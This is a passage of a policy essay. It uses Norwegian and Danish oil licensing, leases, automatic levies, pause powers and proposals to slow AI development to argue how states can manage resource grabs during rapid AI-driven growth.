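Denmark acted even earlier and got a worse result. It gave the A.P. Møller group, the owner of the shipping company Maersk, a 50-year sole concession for the whole country, including its shelf, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *Norway declares sovereignty over continental shelf* (2019). The Danish Energy Agency dates the concession to July 1962 and now lists its end as July 2042. In a 2003 deal, the state agreed to compensate the companies if it raised the tax on oil and gas before 2042, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Maersk locks horns with government on oil deal* (2012). Estimates of the companies' profits from 2004 to 2010 ranged from 88 to 125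 billion kroner, while the state earned about 185 billion. The state still received 60 to 68% of the combined total, but the deal had made any further tax increase very expensive.

Norway's first licences were generous too. Thomassen (2025), in *The Iraqi Connection*, finds that officials worked closely with the oil companies on the early rules and licensed large tracts in 1965. From 1973 the new state company, Statoil, normally received a half share in each new licence, but not in the Ekofisk field.

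The state therefore relied on the 1975 special tax to capture more of Ekofisk's rent. Together with ordinary company tax, it took 75.8% of each extra krone of profit, and 85.8% after an increase in 1980. Gjerde writes in *Tax protest from Amoco* that the companies insisted the 1965 terms were binding. The government replied that parliament could not have promised a tax rate forever. Chevron stayed out of the next licensing round and Amoco stopped developing one small field, but most of the industry remained.

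Norway kept ownership of its oil while it knew very little about how much it had, and decided how to share most of the gain after the price had risen. This partly avoids Collingridge's dilemma, because reserving a resource takes much less knowledge than dividing it well.

The main weakness of reserving resources is that a government needs both authority over them and some warning. Norway received Phillips' application seven months before its decree, but a company that quietly buys pasture doesn't apply to anyone. Most land already has private owners, and gaps in the space treaties leave it unclear who could reserve resources there.

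### Temporary rights

If a state leases a site instead of selling it, the site returns to the state when the lease ends. The state can then change the terms without taking anyone's property, which answers premise 5, the claim that nobody can later undo early holdings. Leasing also reduces the reward for hurrying, since the winner profits from the site for only a few years.

The United States has auctioned offshore oil leases by sealed bid since 1954. The winner pays its bid in advance and a royalty on whatever it produces. It usually loses the lease after five to ten years unless it is producing oil or gas by then. The auction gives the public some of the expected gain, and the royalty gives it more if the lease produces more than expected.

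Norway's officials chose the licensees themselves and used a rising fee to encourage companies to give up areas they did not expect to develop. Gjerde explains in *Rows over royalties* that a company paid 500 kroner a year for each square kilometre it still held after six years, and that the fee then rose to 5,000 kroner over ten years. For a block of 500 square kilometres, the bill would grow from 250,000 to 2.5 million kroner a year. A strict deadline might have led some companies to drill useless wells just to keep their rights.

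A government that regularly grants new rights also has some power over the companies that want them. In the late 1980s Phillips sued the Norwegian state for about 5 billion kroner in royalties it claimed to have overpaid. The energy minister's lawyers thought Phillips had a very strong case, but in July 1990 the minister let the company know that his ministry would not look favourably on its future licence applications if it persisted with the suit. Phillips settled for 221 million kroner and some tax deductions. This power helped the treasury, but an official could just as easily use it to punish a company for exercising its legal rights.

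Short leases also discourage long-lived investment, which is their main defect. The owners of Norway's Ekofisk oil field rebuilt it in the 1990s under a licence term revised to 2028, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Norway Approves Ekofisk Field Redevelopment*.

Explosive growth would make this problem smaller for some investments. Suppose a building earns the same income every year forever. The first five years provide only 29% of its present value if investors can earn 7% a year elsewhere, but 97% if they can double their money every year. With returns that high, a five-year lease would be long enough to justify almost any building worth constructing.

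### Rules that adjust themselves

Legislators can also decide in advance how a tax or duty will change with something that officials measure. This answers premise 4, the claim that legislatures take years to respond, because the tax or duty can then change without another vote.

Norway's petroleum tax works partly in this way. Ordinary company tax takes 22 of every 100 kroner of profit. A special tax then takes 71.8% of the remaining 78, or 56 kroner, so the state receives 78 kroner in total. Revenue rises with the oil price. Norwegian Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system* puts the total for 2025 at about 374 billion kroner.

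Companies keep investing despite the high tax rate because, through the special tax, the state shares their costs as well as their income. Suppose a company spends 100 kroner on a field and later receives 150. Under the special tax alone, the state covers 71.8 kroner of the cost and takes 107.7 of the income. The company has put in 28.2 kroner and received 42.3, so it still earns 50%.

The tax rates themselves do not adjust, however. Parliament raised them in 1975 and 1980, then cut them after the price collapsed in 1986. A formula could have made some of these changes automatically. For example, a levy might take 50% of a site's rent up to $2 million and 80% of anything above that. If the rent rose from $1 million to $8 million, the levy would increase from $0.5 million (50% of the rent) to $5.8 million (72.5%).

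MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest linking rules to growth and capability. A limit on claims in space could start once the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's, or once an intelligence explosion had begun. Governments could agree in advance that such an explosion begins when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope a clear trigger would prevent each step from seeming too small to justify action. But a 1% trigger might leave little time. If the space economy then doubled every year while the Earth's stayed the same size, it would match the Earth's in less than seven years.

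Formulas also need figures that the affected companies cannot easily manipulate. Oil companies often sell to their own affiliates, so a Norwegian council sets an official price for calculating tax. An AI company could similarly lease a valuable site to its own subsidiary for very little. It would also control most of the evidence about how much of its research was being done by AI.

The main defect of automatic rules is that legislators can switch them off when they start to impose losses. In 2001 Sweden adopted a rule that would automatically reduce public pensions if the system's liabilities exceeded its assets. After the financial crisis, parliament changed the formula to make the first cut, which took effect in 2010, smaller. Owners facing an automatic levy would lobby for the same treatment, and they would probably be better organised than pensioners.

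### Title and lease compared

To compare permanent title with leases, suppose a state has 100 identical sites that nobody has used. Each earns $1 million in rent in the first year, and its rent and value double every year. One company takes all 100 at the start for free. The legislature begins work immediately but takes three years to impose a 50% levy on the rent.

With permanent title, the company keeps all the rent for three years and half of it afterwards. In the other case, an existing law limits the company to five-year leases and charges the 50% levy from the first day. After five years, the state auctions new leases, and competing bidders offer annual payments equal to all the rent left after the levy.

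The calculation also assumes that a site is worth ten times its current yearly rent, that everyone expects the levy to continue, and that nobody reinvests the rent. It ignores any fall in investment under the leases. After six years, the results are:

| $ million | Permanent title, levy from year 4 | Five-year leases, levy from year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent the company has received | 3,500 | 1,550 |
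| Rent the state has received | 2,800 | 4,750 |
| Value of the company's future rent | 16,000 | 0 |
| Value of the state's future rent | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| **Company's total** | **19,500** | **1,550** |
| **State's total** | **18,800** | **36,750** |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the leases expiring. If the company had permanent title but paid the levy from the first day, its total would still be $19,150 million. The three-year delay in the levy cost the state only $350 million, because the rents were small then. A legislature that had granted permanent title would need a levy of about 98% from year 4 to leave the company with as little as the leases do.

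Reinvestment makes the lag more expensive. If the company can double its money every year, the rent from each of the first three years grows to $3,200 million by the end of year 6. A levy taking half the rent in those three years would have left the company with $4,800 million less by then.

The leases also have to end in practice. If the state kept renewing them on the old terms, the company's total would again be $19,150 million. This is a realistic danger, because regulators renewed most American radio licences routinely. The leases also need to last at least as long as the lag. With a three-year lag, new terms are ready two years before the leases expire. With a six-year lag, the state would have to renew on the old terms or leave the sites empty for a year.

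Leases could also make the sites less productive, but the state would do worse than under permanent title only if the sites' earnings fell by more than about half.

### A standing power to pause

The governors of Texas and New York could stop data centres quickly because those projects needed permits. Most large purchases of pasture need no permit, but a legislature could create a permit requirement in advance and let an official suspend purchases above a certain size for 90 days. The suspension would lapse unless legislators voted to extend it. This also addresses premise 4, since it separates the quick decision to stop from the slow decision about what to do next. All four emergency laws described earlier passed within 41 days of their triggers, so they would have fitted into such a pause, though the AI Act would not have.

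The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, has a power of this kind. It can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days without going to court first. In the 1970s it kept one company's shares off the market for over a year by repeatedly renewing the suspension. The Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that the commission could not keep renewing a suspension on the same grounds. An expiry date therefore works best if somebody other than the official who imposed the pause can enforce it.

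But court review can be very slow. In June 2013 Norway's energy ministry changed the country's gas pipeline tariffs by regulation, without a new Act. Investors in the pipelines sued, arguing that the ministry had agreed to keep the tariffs unchanged until 2028 and had no authority to amend them. The courts upheld the regulation at every level, according to CMS Law-Now's *Gassled* (2018). The final judgment, the Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2018-1258-A* (2018), came five years after the regulation. An economy that doubled every year would grow 32-fold in that time. If the ministry had been wrong in such an economy, the investors might have lost far more than a court could easily restore.

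Powers delegated to officials also need limits that courts will accept, which the 1933 ban on hot oil lacked. A statute would have to define when an official may pause purchases, for example when one buyer controls a fifth of a region's usable sites.

The main defect of a power to pause purchases once a fifth of the sites are taken is that it could start the race it is meant to prevent. Buyers who expect the pause will hurry to buy before it begins. Legislators could reduce this incentive by applying any later rule to everything bought after a fixed earlier date, because buyers would then know that hurrying might gain them nothing.

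### Slowing the AI transition

A slower transition would make premise 1, that AI brings explosive growth, false at least while the slowdown lasted. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) suggests that the world might agree never to let growth or technological progress exceed five times its 2023 speed. The world economy grew about 3% that year, so the limit would be roughly 15% a year, and output would double about every five years. During a three-year lag, the economy would grow about 1.5-fold, compared with eightfold if output doubled every year.

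Many people in the AI industry want at least the ability to slow down. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI development (Tech Newsday, *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development*, 2026). On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatures, some from senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

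Frontier lab employees signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They were not yet asking for a change of pace, as Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Their request was much more modest than the moratorium on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposed in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures on that proposal.

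Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed "Pacing the Frontier", according to Willison (2026). Altman said on a podcast that it might be necessary to pace AI development to give society time to adapt to new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). He also said that the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. But that pause followed a failure of OpenAI's own systems, so it is weak evidence that the company would slow down to give legislators time if its rivals did not.

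In July 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The voluntary pause held until participants at a conference at Asilomar, in California, agreed on safety rules the following February. But few laboratories could do these experiments, and hardly anyone was making money from them yet.

Rivalry is the main obstacle to restraint in AI. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would gain if all held back, but each does better by continuing whether or not the others stop. States are in a similar position, and secret cheating could be very dangerous. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. Forethought therefore treats verification as an open problem. It suggests research on chips that cannot train AI models,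 and on ways for the United States and China to monitor each other closely enough to verify compliance.

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that the United States and its allies build a large lead, which would let them slow down without falling behind. Other countries might accept this if the leader credibly promised to share the benefits. But a leader that wanted to dominate everyone else would also need a large lead, so rivals would have good reason to doubt the promise.

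Slowing down also means giving up benefits. In the example above, the economy after three years would be 1.5 times its original size instead of eight times. Some people would die of diseases that faster research might have cured. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest starting the acceleration earlier, which would lower the peak speed while giving up less. If researchers made more of the possible improvements to AI software now, fewer would remain for a sudden burst later. This would spread the change over more years, but governments would have to be ready sooner.

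A slowdown in AI development also would not necessarily slow the wealth race, because an investor who expects development to resume can keep buying pasture during the pause. The extra time would help legislators only if they used it to settle ownership, replace sales with leases or adopt a levy.

### The price of speed

Rules made quickly can contain expensive mistakes. In 1972 Norway made oil companies pay royalties sooner, and it later extended the change to licences from 1965, although its own ministry had advised caution about those. Phillips and its partners went to court, and in 1985 the Supreme Court ordered the state to refund over 140 million kroner.

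Haste also gives more influence to people who already have the knowledge. Norway's officials relied on oil companies when they wrote their first rules. An official with 90 days to design a tax on computing power would probably have to ask AI companies how much they used and what it was worth. Regulators could reduce this dependence by hiring their own experts in advance.

Norway's experience also shows how elected politicians can lose control of decisions. Farouk Al-Kasim, an Iraqi geologist, moved to Norway in 1968 and asked the industry ministry whether it needed someone with his training. In spring 1972, he and a lawyer spent a week secretly drafting the proposal for Statoil. Al-Kasim wanted the company to drill and run oil fields itself, while many of his colleagues wanted it only to hold shares. Thomassen thinks the government might well have chosen differently without him, although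 leading Labour politicians already held similar views.

Parliament approved Statoil unanimously, so the public's representatives consented. But Thomassen finds other decisions from those years in which civil servants prevailed over politicians' strongly stated preferences, partly because so many questions had to be answered so quickly. A government that had to make ten times as many decisions would leave more of them to its officials, or to their AI systems.

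Temporary measures may also last much longer than the problems that justified them. In November 1979 President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran, which gave him special economic powers. Such declarations lapse after a year unless renewed, and presidents have renewed this one for more than four decades. In June 2020 Norway gave oil companies temporary tax relief because of the pandemic. If a company submitted a project's plans by the end of 2022, the relief also covers later investment in that project until the planned start of production. Winners of a wealth race would have good reason to seek similar extensions of any emergency rule that favoured them.

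### What to prepare, and what to leave until later

These drawbacks are a reason to wait until the problem is clearer. Officials who wait will know more about which resources are scarce and may have much better AI advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems, such as nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late in the transition. They would prepare now for problems that will arise before AI can help with them, and for those where the chance to act will end early.

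Space is one of their examples of a closing opportunity. In 2025, they expected major new agreements on its use by around 2027, and noted that the last important one had lasted almost 60 years. They suggest at least a temporary ban on sending probes to settle other star systems without broad international approval. This would leave the hardest ownership questions to people with better advice and prevent anyone from deciding them first by launching a probe.

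Agreements to share resources may also be easier to reach while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China should each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one country has won, it has much less reason to agree. The argument is weaker if a country's leaders already feel sure of winning, or care mainly about having more than their rival.

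Forethought suggests that governments promise early to respect one another's sovereignty and agree on a default division of future resources. It also proposes a norm against starting an intelligence explosion without the consent of most other nations, unless somebody else has already started one. It further suggests a constitutional convention of 1,000 people, chosen from nations in proportion to their population, with a first round lasting a year. The United States would have about 42 seats. The country with the most advanced AI seems unlikely to accept the result unless it committed itself before its lead became clear. If the economy doubled every year, the convention would also have to finish most of its work before the fastest growth began.

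How safely a government can wait depends largely on what it gives away in the meantime. Denmark and Norway made their first decisions about the North Sea when they knew almost nothing about its oil. Denmark gave one group exclusive rights for 50 years, while Norway kept the resource and licensed it in parts. A government unsure what its deserts, seabed or spare grid capacity will be worth could keep ownership, as Norway did, by offering short leases and postponing any permanent sale.

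Private land is harder to protect in this way, but a legislature could announce now that it will tax any extraordinary rise in rents, whoever owns the land by then. Buyers who believed this would have less reason to hurry, but they might doubt it because a later legislature can repeal the tax. Norway's government relied on the same power to change earlier tax law in 1975, when it told the oil companies that the parliament of 1965 could not have fixed their tax rate forever.
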